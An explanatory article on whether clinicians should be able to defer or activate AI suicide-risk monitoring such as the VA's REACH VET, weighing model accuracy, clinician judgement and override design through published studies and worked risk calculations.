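# Letting clinicians defer or activate AI suicide-risk monitoring for individual patients, with recorded explanations

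## What suicide-risk monitoring does and what clinicians could switch

In suicide-risk monitoring, a statistical or machine-learning program called a risk model repeatedly scores patients for suicide risk, using data that the health system already holds about them. If a score is high enough, a doctor, nurse or suicide-prevention worker gets a prompt to act, perhaps by asking about suicidal thoughts or telephoning the patient. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the health-care arm of the United States Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), has run a national programme of this kind since 2017. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* names Mayo Clinic and Kaiser Permanente among the other health networks that have turned to machine learning for the same purpose.

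Suicide-risk monitoring is appealing partly because most people who die by suicide in the United States have recent medical records. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% had a health-care visit in the year before their death. Asking patients directly about suicidal thoughts misses many of these people. *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of VA slides by McCarthy, reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on that question in a common depression questionnaire.

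Clinicians may know things about a patient that the records miss. A psychiatrist may have just spent an hour with a patient whose score is high because of something that happened last year. A family doctor may be frightened for a patient whose score is low because he rarely comes in. In *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*, McKernan, Clayton and Walsh (2018) of Vanderbilt University recommended that health systems let clinicians defer or activate monitoring for a patient if they explain why. No known trial has tested the complete mechanism, so the evidence comes from its parts and from close precedents.

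### From the health record to a member of staff

Take a hypothetical veteran of 50 who gets his care at a VHA hospital. His record shows depression, an old suicide attempt and two recent emergency visits. Once a month a programme named REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment) scores him, along with everyone else who has used VHA care in the past two years. The original model was a logistic regression with 61 variables, covering diagnoses, medication, use of services, earlier attempts and personal details such as age. Each variable had a fixed weight, which the developers had set in 2017. The program multiplied each entry in his record by its weight, added up the results and converted the sum into a probability *p* that he would die by suicide in the next 30 days:

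*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₆₁x₆₁))

where the *x* values are the entries from the record, the *b* values from b₁ onwards are their weights, and b₀ is a constant that sets the baseline.

The program acts on a patient's probability only if it ranks in the top 0.1% at their hospital. The threshold (the score at or above which a patient counts as high risk) therefore depends on the other patients there. Two veterans with the same score can be labeled differently because they attend different hospitals, and a patient whose score stays the same can drop off the list because other patients' scores rose.

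If the veteran is above the line, his name appears on a dashboard, and the hospital's REACH VET coordinator finds the right clinician and passes the name on. According to McCarthy, the clinician then re-evaluates his care, considers additions to it, contacts him and documents these steps in his record. One common addition is a safety plan, a short written agreement on warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. Staff already have some discretion at this last stage. An official told Congress in 2025 that staff either contact the veteran or first review the information and decide whether outreach is necessary, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions*.

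An outreach list works well for a score calculated monthly. Models that run in real time can instead inform staff during an appointment through clinical decision support, which is software that gives staff patient-specific information or prompts during care. An interruptive alert is a pop-up that the clinician must respond to before continuing. A non-interruptive alert, such as an icon, only appears in the chart. A trial at Vanderbilt has compared the two. The way staff receive the information matters for the design of any off-switch, because a clinician who wants fewer pop-ups may not want to stop the scoring or take the patient off a colleague's call list.

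Monitoring can use more than the health record. Nextgov/FCW describes a VA system that looks for signs of crisis in veterans' survey comments, and a project to find mentions of gun access in clinicians' notes. The VA's 2024 inventory listed that project as still in acquisition or development. The VA is also preparing to analyse the sound and wording of calls to its crisis line, according to *VA Lists Suicide Prevention, EHR Applications in AI Inventory* (Smith, 2026). Scoring patients' messages to their clinicians, phone data or conversations with AI systems would meet the same definition if a health system did it repeatedly and sent the high scores to staff.

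### Why most flags are false positives

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, recomputed the original model's scores for five months of 2018 and checked what happened to each patient over the following 30 days. Their monthly averages were:

| Outcome within 30 days | All patients (about 6.28 million) | Top 0.1% (about 6,276) | Share of the top 0.1% with the outcome | Share of all cases outside the top 0.1% |
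|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 179 | 3.4 | 0.054% | 98.1% |
| Suicide attempt or death | 2,236 | 325 | 5.2% | 85.5% |

So about one flagged patient in 1,850 died by suicide that month. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who later have the predicted event, was about 0.05 per cent.

Flagged patients died by suicide at 19 times the rate of everyone else, but their risk was still low because the starting risk was very low. By Bayes' rule, the odds of suicide after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of patients who later die by suicide that the model flags, divided by the share of other patients that it flags. REACH VET flagged 1.9% of the patients who died and 0.1% of those who did not, a ratio of about 19. The starting risk was 2.85 in 100,000, so the risk after a flag was roughly 54 in 100,000.

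Better modelling could raise the figure by only a limited amount. Even if a model had put all 179 people who died by suicide that month on its list of 6,276, more than 97% of the people listed would have been false positives.

The second row of the table shows that about one flagged patient in 19 attempted or died by suicide within the month, a serious risk by any clinical standard, although the developers had trained the model on deaths alone. The numbers also rise over a longer period. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) report that 84 of 30,288 flagged patients died by suicide within six months, or about one in 360. A clinician who calls a flag false should therefore specify which event they expect the patient to avoid, and over what period. The figures of Harris and colleagues are limited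 because they reconstructed the scores years later, and because REACH VET was running in 2018, so outreach may have prevented some of the events that the model predicted. They think the effect of outreach was minimal.

Psychiatrists have known for decades that suicide-risk ratings mostly flag people who will not die by suicide and miss many who will. In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) revisit a 1983 study in which Alex Pokorny assessed 4,800 men admitted to a veterans' hospital in Houston. He rated 803 of them as high risk. Over five years, 30 of those men died by suicide, as did 37 of the men he had rated lower. Nielssen and colleagues conclude that services should stop allocating treatment by risk tier. They argue that a burdensome intervention is hard to justify for a group in which almost everyone is a false positive, and that it is hard to justify withholding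 an effective and harmless one from everyone else. Their argument is strongest against coercive measures such as detention. It is weaker against using risk tiers to decide whom to telephone when a clinic lacks the resources to call six million people.

A clinician who paused monitoring for a randomly chosen flagged patient in 2018 would have seen no suicide that month about 1,849 times out of 1,850, so the absence of a death is almost no evidence that the pause was wise. Since 98% of the suicides were among people not on the list, there is at least as much reason to let clinicians add patients as to let them remove them.

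### What changed for flagged patients

A programme with low predictive value can still be useful, depending on what staff do with the list. McCarthy and colleagues evaluated this for REACH VET, without randomisation. A simple before-and-after comparison would have misled them, because patients enter the top 0.1% at a bad moment, often after a crisis, and many would have improved anyway.

They used a triple-differences design instead. For each outcome, they measured the change from the six months before a patient entered the top tier to the six months after, then subtracted the same change among patients just below the threshold, who were in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%. They ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to calculate the same difference for those years, and subtracted it from the newer one. The result is the part of the change that appeared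 only in flagged patients and only once REACH VET was running. The analysis covered 173,313 people, of whom 40,816 were in the top tier during the programme.

The probability of a documented suicide attempt fell by two percentage points before adjustment for age and sex, and by about five after. Among patients without a safety plan in the previous two years, the probability of getting a new one rose by about eight points. Flagged patients also completed slightly more outpatient appointments and had slightly fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits.

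The evaluation found no difference in deaths from suicide or any other cause, but it could easily have missed a difference. McCarthy and colleagues calculated that they would have needed at least 430,598 observations to detect a 10% fall in suicide over six months, and they had 146,223 with a known cause of death. McCarthy reports that a follow-up analysis in 2025 again found no effect on mortality.

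The result on attempts deserves moderate trust. The groups' trends already differed slightly before patients entered the tier, which weakens a design of this type. However, staff who pay closer attention to a patient will probably record more of that patient's attempts, which would hide some of the benefit. The study also could not separate the effects of the safety plans, the calls and the review of treatment, so it is not known which of them produced the benefit. A patient taken off the list would lose the review and call that come with it, and these may help even a patient whose risk the model estimated wrongly.

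### How accurate the models are now

The VA replaced the REACH VET model with version 2.0 in June 2025. Government Executive (2024) had reported that the department was considering additional variables specific to women veterans, including intimate partner violence, military sexual trauma and conditions such as endometriosis. Pressure to add them came partly from a 24% rise in the suicide rate among women veterans between 2020 and 2021. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) confirms that version 2.0 includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and excludes race and ethnicity.

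The new model is also much larger. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, its developers combined several prediction methods and used 650 predictors and data on more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019. The laboratory claims that the model identifies cases better, concentrates more of the risk among the highest-ranked patients and performs equitably across demographic groups, but its summary gives no figures. The 2018 numbers therefore describe the old model. The ceiling still applies to the new one, however, because it depends on the size of the list and the rarity of suicide. As long as the VA flags the top 0.1% each month and monthly suicide deaths stay near 180, at most about 3% of flagged patients can die by suicide within the month.

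For the field as a whole, two systematic reviews from the autumn of 2025 reach conclusions that sound opposed. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies. In studies that followed a group of patients over time, models that predicted suicide caught 45% of the cases and correctly cleared 95% of the people who did not die. The positive predictive value was 6%, with a base rate of 0.7% a year. Their likelihood ratios ran from about 6.5 to 10, and the review shows how much the setting matters at a ratio of 10:

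- For suicide in the general population, at 0.01% a year, the positive predictive value is 0.1%.
- For suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, at 2%, it is 17%.
- For repeated self-harm in that same year, at 16%, it is 66%.

Spittal and colleagues judge this too inaccurate both for screening and for deciding who gets treatment.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They reviewed 167 models and measured accuracy mostly by the C index, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the event above one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. In tests on new data, the median was 0.81, similar to models in heart disease, and the review calls pessimism about suicide prediction not evidence-based. But researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models this way, and the review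 singles out five as good. Two of those five, which predict suicide death, overestimated the risk two- to fourfold among patients above the 99.5th percentile of predicted risk.

The two reviews mostly measure different things, so both can be right. A model can rank patients sensibly by risk even though nearly everyone near the top survives. That ranking may be enough to allocate a limited number of phone calls, but it is not enough to tell a clinician that a particular patient is about to attempt suicide, which is the use where overrides arise.

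Accuracy also varies within a single health system. An earlier study, *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model*, found a C index of 0.836 across the system but 0.634 among psychiatric inpatients. This is probably because most psychiatric inpatients have the risk factors the model uses, so those factors no longer distinguish between them. Psychiatrists may therefore have better grounds to doubt a score than clinicians elsewhere in the hospital, although clinicians' own predictions are fallible too.

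### The recommendation of 2018

McKernan and colleagues, writing when expectations were higher, cited recent models with accuracy above 90% and precision (positive predictive value) above 80%. They rightly warned that these figures came from case-control studies and might not hold up in practice. Such studies often compare equal numbers of people with and without the event, which makes a rare event look common and inflates precision.

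The paper is a short ethical argument with no experiment. Its authors came from psychiatry, law, bioethics and biomedical informatics, and they worried that a score might trigger monitoring, evaluation or even involuntary hospitalisation. They grouped their advice under consent, controls and communication.

Under consent, they want health systems to tell patients and clinicians that the algorithm can be wrong and that it reads sensitive material such as psychiatric notes. Patients with the capacity to decide should be able to opt out of the monitoring altogether, even if this makes the system more complicated to run. Consent should expire, and health systems should ask for it again each year as the technology changes. Under communication, they want focus groups with the people affected and materials to help clinicians talk with people the algorithm has flagged.

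Controls are the institution's own checks. A health system should decide what percentage of at-risk patients to monitor, set up a multidisciplinary oversight panel, ask clinicians for feedback, log the model's successes and failures, and retrain it. The paper's table lists these items along with "Create a system for providers to defer or activate risk monitoring with explanation."

The paper does not specify who may defer monitoring, for how long, what stops in the meantime or what counts as an explanation. The surrounding text gives some idea of the purpose. McKernan and colleagues point out that data glitches and software updates can cause people to be labeled high risk by mistake, and they want feedback loops in which clinicians and the model correct each other's misclassifications. They also propose research to compare a model informed by clinicians with one that works alone. A record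 of when and why clinicians disagreed with the score would help with that comparison. On this reading, the explanation is the clinician's recorded reason for the override. It differs from a model explanation, which the system generates to show why a score is high.

### Dismissing, deferring and activating

An override is any clinician action that departs from what the monitoring system would do by default. Everyday software already allows something similar but weaker, a dismissal, which closes one alert once. For example, a pop-up might appear when an emergency physician opens the chart of a woman with a broken wrist, and he closes it because a psychiatrist is already with her. If another doctor opens the chart an hour later, the pop-up comes back.

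A deferral pauses some or all of the monitoring of one patient for a stated time. The psychiatrist of the hypothetical veteran has just interviewed him about suicide and written a safety plan with him. She sees no use in a stranger also calling him that week, so she pauses outreach for 30 days and records why. The scoring may well continue in the background. The pause ends on a set date, its expiry, unless she renews it. It can also have a re-trigger, an event such as an emergency visit for an overdose, that ends it sooner. The opt-out described in the 2018 paper is the patient's decision, not the clinician's, and removes him from monitoring altogether.

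An activation switches monitoring on for a patient whom the system has not selected. Suppose a family doctor is worried about a farmer who has lost his son and started giving away his tools. He visits the clinic about once every two years, so his record is nearly empty and his risk score is low. She activates monitoring for 60 days and records what she saw. During that time, a missed appointment or a new prescription prompts a nurse to call him. The closest tool in routine use is the VHA's high-risk flag, a chart marker for patients whom staff judge to be at high risk. Activation cannot help people whom the health system never sees. The VA told Nextgov/FCW that around 60% of veterans who died by suicide had received no VHA care in the two years before their death.

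## Deciding when a clinician should overrule the model

The psychiatrist could pause outreach to the hypothetical veteran without thinking his score was wrong, because she had just done what the score should have prompted. The farmer's doctor made a bolder claim, that she could see a danger the model had missed. A clinician who defers monitoring because a patient seems safe makes an equally bold claim, that the patient is safer than the score indicates. Whether a health system should accept such claims depends on how well clinicians judge suicide risk, and on whether their knowledge adds anything to the score.

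### Gaps and errors in the data

A risk model can use only what is in the record. Diagnoses and prescriptions are coded, but an eviction or a divorce may appear only in a doctor's notes, or nowhere. *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients* studied 4,661 patients discharged from emergency departments after a visit for suicidal thoughts. Adding psychosocial facts from the notes to a model of clinical data significantly improved its predictions of suicide attempts, and chronic stress was the strongest predictor. Clinicians therefore learn useful things that the coded data lack. Part of clinicians' advantage over the model may be temporary, since a model that can read notes will have the same facts.

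Records can also be wrong, and the best evidence on whether staff notice comes from child protection. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a model gave each report a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be placed outside the home reached 18, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A software fault fed the model wrong inputs, many of them zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

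Workers investigated 66% of the reports with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those given the label because of the fault. They did better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. The outcomes mostly supported their decisions, as more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

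These results are encouraging for human judgement, but they support activation better than deferral. Workers still investigated most of the reports that were mistakenly labelled mandatory, and outside the highest scores they showed no clear skill at spotting inflated ones. They may also have acted on what they heard in the call without noticing any error. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers could still look up the original records and had learned the job before the model existed. A clinician who doubts a suicide-risk score needs the same access to the entries behind it.

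Discretion can also allow prejudice to affect decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. De-Arteaga's team saw no comparable racial difference at the hotline.

### How well clinicians predict suicide attempts

Researchers usually evaluate predictions of this kind by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of patients with the event who score at or above it (the sensitivity) against the share of patients without the event who do. For a yes-or-no outcome, the AUC equals the C index, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.60 means that if researchers repeatedly paired a random patient who attempted suicide with a random patient who did not, the first would have the higher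 score in about 60 of 100 pairs. A clinician cannot determine from the AUC whether a predicted risk of 2% is accurate, or how many false positives a given threshold will produce.

*Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes a study of 89,957 patients and 2,577 clinicians at 12 hospitals in Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, between 2019 and 2023. For each assessment, clinicians interviewed the patient face to face using set questions about suicide risk, then rated the risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers looked for emergency visits with a recorded suicide attempt in the following 90 days. They also trained models on the 87 items that clinicians filled in during the assessments.

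| Setting | Patients with an attempt within 90 days | AUC of clinicians' overall rating | AUC of best model using their 87 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Clinicians' ratings were least accurate in the emergency department, where attempts were most common and a wrong deferral would do the most harm. Yet the models used only information the clinicians had collected. The clinicians asked useful questions and recorded useful answers, but combined them less well than a statistical model could. This is a reason to distrust an overall rating alone as grounds for an override, and to give more weight to the specific observations behind it.

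The gap is probably smaller than it appears in the table. A four-level rating produces many ties, which a finely graded score avoids. Clinicians also act on their ratings. If a doctor rates a patient as high risk and arranges care that prevents an attempt, the study counts the rating as a mistake. This problem affected the models less because they were trained on outcomes after treatment.

*Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) compared clinicians' predictions with those of a model that used the health record. The treating clinicians estimated how likely each of 1,818 psychiatric patients in Massachusetts General Hospital's emergency department was to attempt suicide. For the next month, predictions from the clinicians' answers had an AUC of 0.67, against 0.71 for the model. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.75, so the clinicians may have known something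 that the record did not contain, although with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05 the gain could be due to chance. A questionnaire that patients filled in on a tablet reached 0.76 by itself, and adding the clinicians' answers raised that only to 0.77. At six months, the clinicians' AUC was 0.60. The comparison was slightly unfair to the clinicians, because the survey asked about risk if the patient went untreated, and most patients in an emergency department get some treatment.

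Other studies also found limits in clinicians' judgment of risk. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues, which found that clinicians' predictions identified only 31% of the patients who later harmed themselves and correctly classified 85% of those who did not. It also cites Randall and colleagues, who found that clinicians predicted attempts moderately well (AUC 0.73) but deaths no better than chance. In *Effect of Patient and Therapist Factors on Suicide Risk Assessment*, Berman, Stark and colleagues (2015) gave 333 clinicians written case descriptions and found that the clinicians' own religiosity and relationship status predicted how much risk they saw.

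Clinicians' judgement and the model's score are both weak predictors, and neither is accurate enough to be preferred by default when they disagree. *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items* reports that clinicians' overall judgement predicted repeated self-harm at least as well as the older checklists and scales did. Spittal and colleagues concluded that machine-learning models were no better than those older scales.

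### Combining an interview with the model

If two weak predictors miss different at-risk patients, using both can catch more of them. In *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022) tested this on 120,398 adult visits at Vanderbilt between June 2019 and September 2020. Nurses asked the patients the brief Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), which has up to six questions about suicidal thoughts, plans and behaviour. A risk model silently scored the same patients, so its scores could not influence their care.

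In predicting suicide attempts within 30 days, the model had an AUC of 0.73, and a statistical score based on C-SSRS answers had an AUC of 0.82. Combinations of the two had AUCs of up to 0.89. Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported that about one in 200 patients in the top tenth of scores by either method alone attempted suicide within 30 days, compared with about three in 200 in the top tenth by the combined method.

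The combination with the highest AUC used the C-SSRS alone for patients who gave any worrying answer, and the model for patients who reported no suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Under this rule, the model's score counted only when the interview was reassuring, so a reassuring interview could not cancel it.

The two methods missed different people. Of the 514 attempts within 180 days, 237 followed visits that only the C-SSRS score placed in its top tenth, and 73 followed visits that only the model did. A quarter of the cases that only the model caught had no earlier diagnosis of suicidal thoughts or attempts, compared with 7% of those that only the C-SSRS caught. The patients only the model caught were also more often men and had longer medical records. The C-SSRS interview was most accurate over the next week and less accurate over six months, while the model's accuracy improved slightly.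 An interview can therefore justify overriding the model soon after it takes place, but becomes a weaker reason as time passes.

A clinician who overrides a score combines the two sources in her head rather than with the formulas Wilimitis and colleagues used. It is not yet clear whether clinicians do this well. A randomised trial of 4,000 psychiatric emergency patients is testing whether giving clinicians the risk score reduces later suicide attempts. Syfrah lists the trial as having started in February 2025 and still recruiting.

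### Patients who deny suicidal thoughts

The most natural reason to defer monitoring is that the patient said no when asked about suicide. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026) shows how risky this can be. The study examined 26,896 emergency visits at a hospital of the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides health care to Native Americans. The hospital's policy was to screen all emergency patients with the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, a set of four short questions with a fifth for anyone who answers yes. The main analysis covers only the 63% of visits at which staff recorded a result. Of 55 patients who attempted suicide or died by it within 90 days of a visit, 41 had never screened positive in that period, including everyone who died.

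The researchers then compared ways to use the screen alongside a model. The model's high-risk group contained 43% of the visits that were followed by an attempt or death. Also requiring a positive screen cut that share to 13%, while the positive predictive value rose only from 3.5% to 5.0%. A policy that let staff drop every flag after a negative screen would have the same effect, losing about 70% of the true cases the model had caught. Goklish and colleagues instead recommend using the model to check negative screens, so that staff reassess patients who deny suicidal thoughts but have high scores.

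Some of the 41 patients may have had nothing to hide because they weren't suicidal when staff asked. Nobody had validated the questions in Native American communities, and staff asked them sometimes aloud and sometimes on paper. The study also covers only one tribal community. But concealment is a problem elsewhere. Nock and colleagues note that patients often disclose sensitive information more readily to a computer than to a clinician.

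### Family, faith and hope

A patient's reasons for living, such as having young children, going to church or making plans for the summer, often reassure clinicians. Suicide-risk assessments commonly list these as protective factors, and it is tempting to cite them as grounds for a deferral because they are specific and easy to write down.

*Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues, 2025) tested whether protective factors were linked with suicide, using 269,374 evaluations of 153,736 patients from late 2019 to the end of 2020. The VHA's evaluation form lists 14 such factors, including social support, hope for the future and religious beliefs against suicide. After adjustment for demographic details, diagnoses and the other answers on the form, none had a clear link with suicide over the next 30 days or the next year. Even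 before adjustment, clinicians had noted good personal relationships slightly more often in evaluations that came within 30 days before a suicide (65%) than in the rest (61%).

The study can't rule out a modest effect of family or faith, because only 144 evaluations preceded a suicide within 30 days. Personal traits or beliefs against suicide were associated with a 19% lower rate over a year, but this difference was smaller than the researchers had set as meaningful. Most of the patients were also already at high risk, and a factor that matters among healthy people may matter less in a crisis. Still, a clinician who defers monitoring because of a patient's family or faith has no good evidence that these will keep the patient safe.

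The warning signs were more informative. With the same adjustments, suicidal thoughts were associated with about three times the rate of suicide within 30 days, access to a firearm with 2.6 times the rate, and direct preparations and attempts to obtain lethal means with about twice the rate. These are better reasons to activate monitoring than a general impression that a patient is doing badly.

### How far a negative assessment lowers the risk

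Suppose a hypothetical patient has a 2% risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days, and his doctor carries out an assessment that finds nothing alarming. Assume that such assessments have a sensitivity of 60%, so they detect 60 of every 100 patients who go on to make an attempt, and a specificity of 80%, so they clear 80 of every 100 who do not. The likelihood ratio of a negative result is the share of future attempters whom the assessment wrongly clears, divided by the share of other patients whom it rightly clears:

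(1 − 0.60) / 0.80 = 0.5

His odds before the assessment were 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.0102, which is a risk of about 1%. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 10,000 patients like him, 200 will attempt suicide, and 80 of them will test negative. Of the 9,800 who will not attempt suicide, 7,840 will also test negative. So 80 of the 7,920 patients with a negative result, or about 1%, will attempt suicide.

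The doctor's assessment has halved the patient's estimated risk, but the patient is still far from safe. How much the estimate falls depends heavily on the quality of the assessment. The next table uses figures from real studies instead of the assumed ones and applies each to the same 2% starting risk. The studies measured different outcomes over different periods, so the results show a plausible range rather than a ranking.

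| What reassured the clinician | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed assessment | 60% | 80% | 0.50 | 1.0% |
| No worrying C-SSRS answer (Wilimitis and colleagues) | 69% | 96% | 0.32 | 0.7% |
| No suicidal thoughts recorded in a VHA evaluation (Saulnier and colleagues) | 89% | 33% | 0.34 | 0.7% |
| Clinician's rating of low acute risk in the same evaluations | 49% | 69% | 0.73 | 1.5% |
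| Clinician's prediction of no self-harm (Woodford and colleagues) | 31% | 85% | 0.81 | 1.6% |
| Negative four-question screen (Goklish and colleagues) | 18% | 97% | 0.85 | 1.7% |

Clinicians had rated acute risk as low in 73 of the 144 VHA evaluations done within 30 days before a suicide, but had recorded no suicidal thoughts in only 16. The absence of recorded suicidal thoughts was therefore more reassuring than a low overall risk rating, which fits the pattern at Mass General Brigham. However, the number of deaths is small, and the researchers counted "unknown" answers as no suicidal thoughts.

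The two short screens performed very differently, so a health system should measure how well its own screen performs before accepting a negative result as grounds for deferral. The arithmetic also assumes that an assessment works as well in patients the model has flagged as in everyone else, and Wilimitis and colleagues caution that this needs testing. In a rough check using the averages published by Goklish and colleagues, a negative screen would have lowered the 90-day risk from 3.5% to about 3.1% among patients their model rated as high risk.

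Whether a fall to 1% justifies a deferral depends on the patient's starting risk and the threshold for high risk. The same assumed assessment would lower a 10% risk to about 5%, still above the first patient's starting risk. If a health system treated everyone above 1.5% as high risk, a patient at 2% would need a negative result with a likelihood ratio below about 0.75 to fall below the threshold. The assumed assessment would be enough, but a clinician's unaided prediction, with a likelihood ratio of 0.81, would leave the patient above it.

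### Grounds for deferral and activation

A deferral is easiest to justify when it does not require the clinician to predict that the patient will survive. If the model counted another patient's overdose, its score mixes two people's histories, and staff should correct the record and run the model again. If a clinician has just assessed the patient and agreed a safety plan with him, further outreach may only repeat her work, even if his risk is still high. The plan matters as much as his reassuring answers, which on their own might only halve his estimated risk.

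A weak reason can add to a strong one but should not justify a deferral by itself. Clinicians can reasonably activate monitoring with less certainty than they need to defer it, because a mistaken activation uses some staff time and reduces the patient's privacy, while a mistaken deferral may remove help from someone who needs it. Lack of time is unrelated to the patient's condition, so it is a problem for managers to solve through staffing or a higher threshold. No study has tested the following classification, which applies the evidence above to likely cases.

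| Strength | Ground | Override | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | The score depends on wrong data | Deferral until staff correct the record and rescore the patient | The score does not describe this patient |
| Strong | A recent, completed structured assessment, with a safety plan and follow-up in place | Deferral of duplicate outreach | Staff have already done what the flag would prompt |
| Strong | New suicidal thoughts, preparations or attempts to obtain lethal means | Activation, alongside immediate care | These signs went with higher rates of suicide among veterans |
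| Strong | A serious, specific change in a patient with a sparse record | Activation | The model has little information to use |
| Weak | The patient seems well | Deferral | Clinicians' impressions predict poorly, and patients may conceal intent |
| Weak | Family, faith or hope for the future | Deferral | None had a clear link with suicide in the VHA evaluations |
| Weak | Unease that the clinician cannot connect to anything seen or heard | Activation | It is a reason to question the patient further first |
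| Unacceptable | No time to respond | Deferral | It has no bearing on the patient's risk or care |
| Unacceptable | Most flags are false positives | Deferral | This applies equally to every flagged patient |
| Unacceptable | Monitoring would replace urgent care | Activation | A patient in immediate danger needs help before the next score |

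## Designing a deferral: what stops, for how long and who may order it

The psychiatrist who has just assessed the hypothetical veteran wants to spare him a phone call from a stranger, but she has no reason to stop the software from calculating his score. If her hospital has only one switch for both, turning off the calls also stops the scoring, and nobody will see his score rise if he gets worse the following week.

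### Four things a deferral can stop

A health system can build separate switches for four parts of its monitoring:

- the scoring itself
- the display of the score, or of a warning icon, in the patient's chart
- interruptive alerts
- outreach by a central team

The display, the alerts and the outreach all depend on the scoring, so a clinician who switches off the scoring stops all three and also removes any chance that a rising score will end the deferral. The display, alerts and outreach don't depend on one another. A central team can call a patient whose doctors see no pop-ups, and an icon can stay in the chart when the pop-ups are off.

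Clinicians rarely need to stop every part of the monitoring. If outreach would only repeat care the patient has just had, they can stop just the outreach. Pausing the pop-ups is enough for a ward team that has read the same warning six times in a morning. If a score is based on another patient's data, staff should mark it as wrong in the chart until they correct it. Stopping the scoring itself saves almost no staff time because it is automated, and the only strong reason to stop it is that the patient has opted out.

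| Action | What stops | What continues | Cost if the clinician is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | One alert, once | Everything else | Staff lose one prompt, and a later alert can replace it |
| Short snooze | Pop-ups for some hours or a day | Scoring, icon and outreach | Nobody gets a prompt for the rest of the visit, which may be the patient's only one that month |
| Muting | Pop-ups, and outreach if the clinician chooses, for days or weeks | Scoring and icon | Staff carry out fewer assessments, but a rising score can bring the alerts back |
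| Full removal | All four parts | Only what staff do unprompted | No score can reveal the mistake, so staff learn of it from the patient, the family or an emergency department |

Some clinicians already want these finer controls. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, 15 of whom were clinicians who receive alerts. One wanted to minimise an alert and come back to it later. Another asked why the software kept warning of sepsis in a patient whose blood pressure the team had already recorded as normally low. But staff who approve alerts described pressure from colleagues who would rather have too many alerts than too few. About 430 invited people never replied, so the interviews may overrepresent those with strong views. They still suggest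 that a proposal for deferral will meet resistance from people who worry about missed alerts.

### The Vanderbilt trial

Colin Walsh, who co-wrote the 2018 recommendation, later led a randomised trial that shows how much the pop-up matters. The trial, reported in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025), ran in three neurology clinics at Vanderbilt from August 2022 to February 2023. These clinics did not screen every patient for suicide risk, although some neurological diseases raise it.

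When a patient checked in, a risk model estimated their probability of attempting suicide within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the software randomly assigned the visit to one of two alert designs. The team's earlier work had set the threshold at 3% for places where staff screen everyone. Of 7,732 visits, 596 reached the threshold, involving 561 patients and 71 clinicians.

In the interruptive design, a pop-up appeared together with an icon in the patient's summary panel. If the clinician dismissed the pop-up, the icon stayed. In the non-interruptive design, the panel showed only the words "elevated suicide risk score". Hovering over them opened the same pop-up, and the clinician could respond in the same way.

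| Result | Pop-up and icon (289 visits) | Icon only (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |
| Share of decisions to assess that led to a documented assessment | 52% | 92% |

The rate of decisions to assess was about 11 times higher with the pop-up. Walsh and colleagues describe it as 18 times higher, but that figure is the odds ratio (17.7, 95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8).

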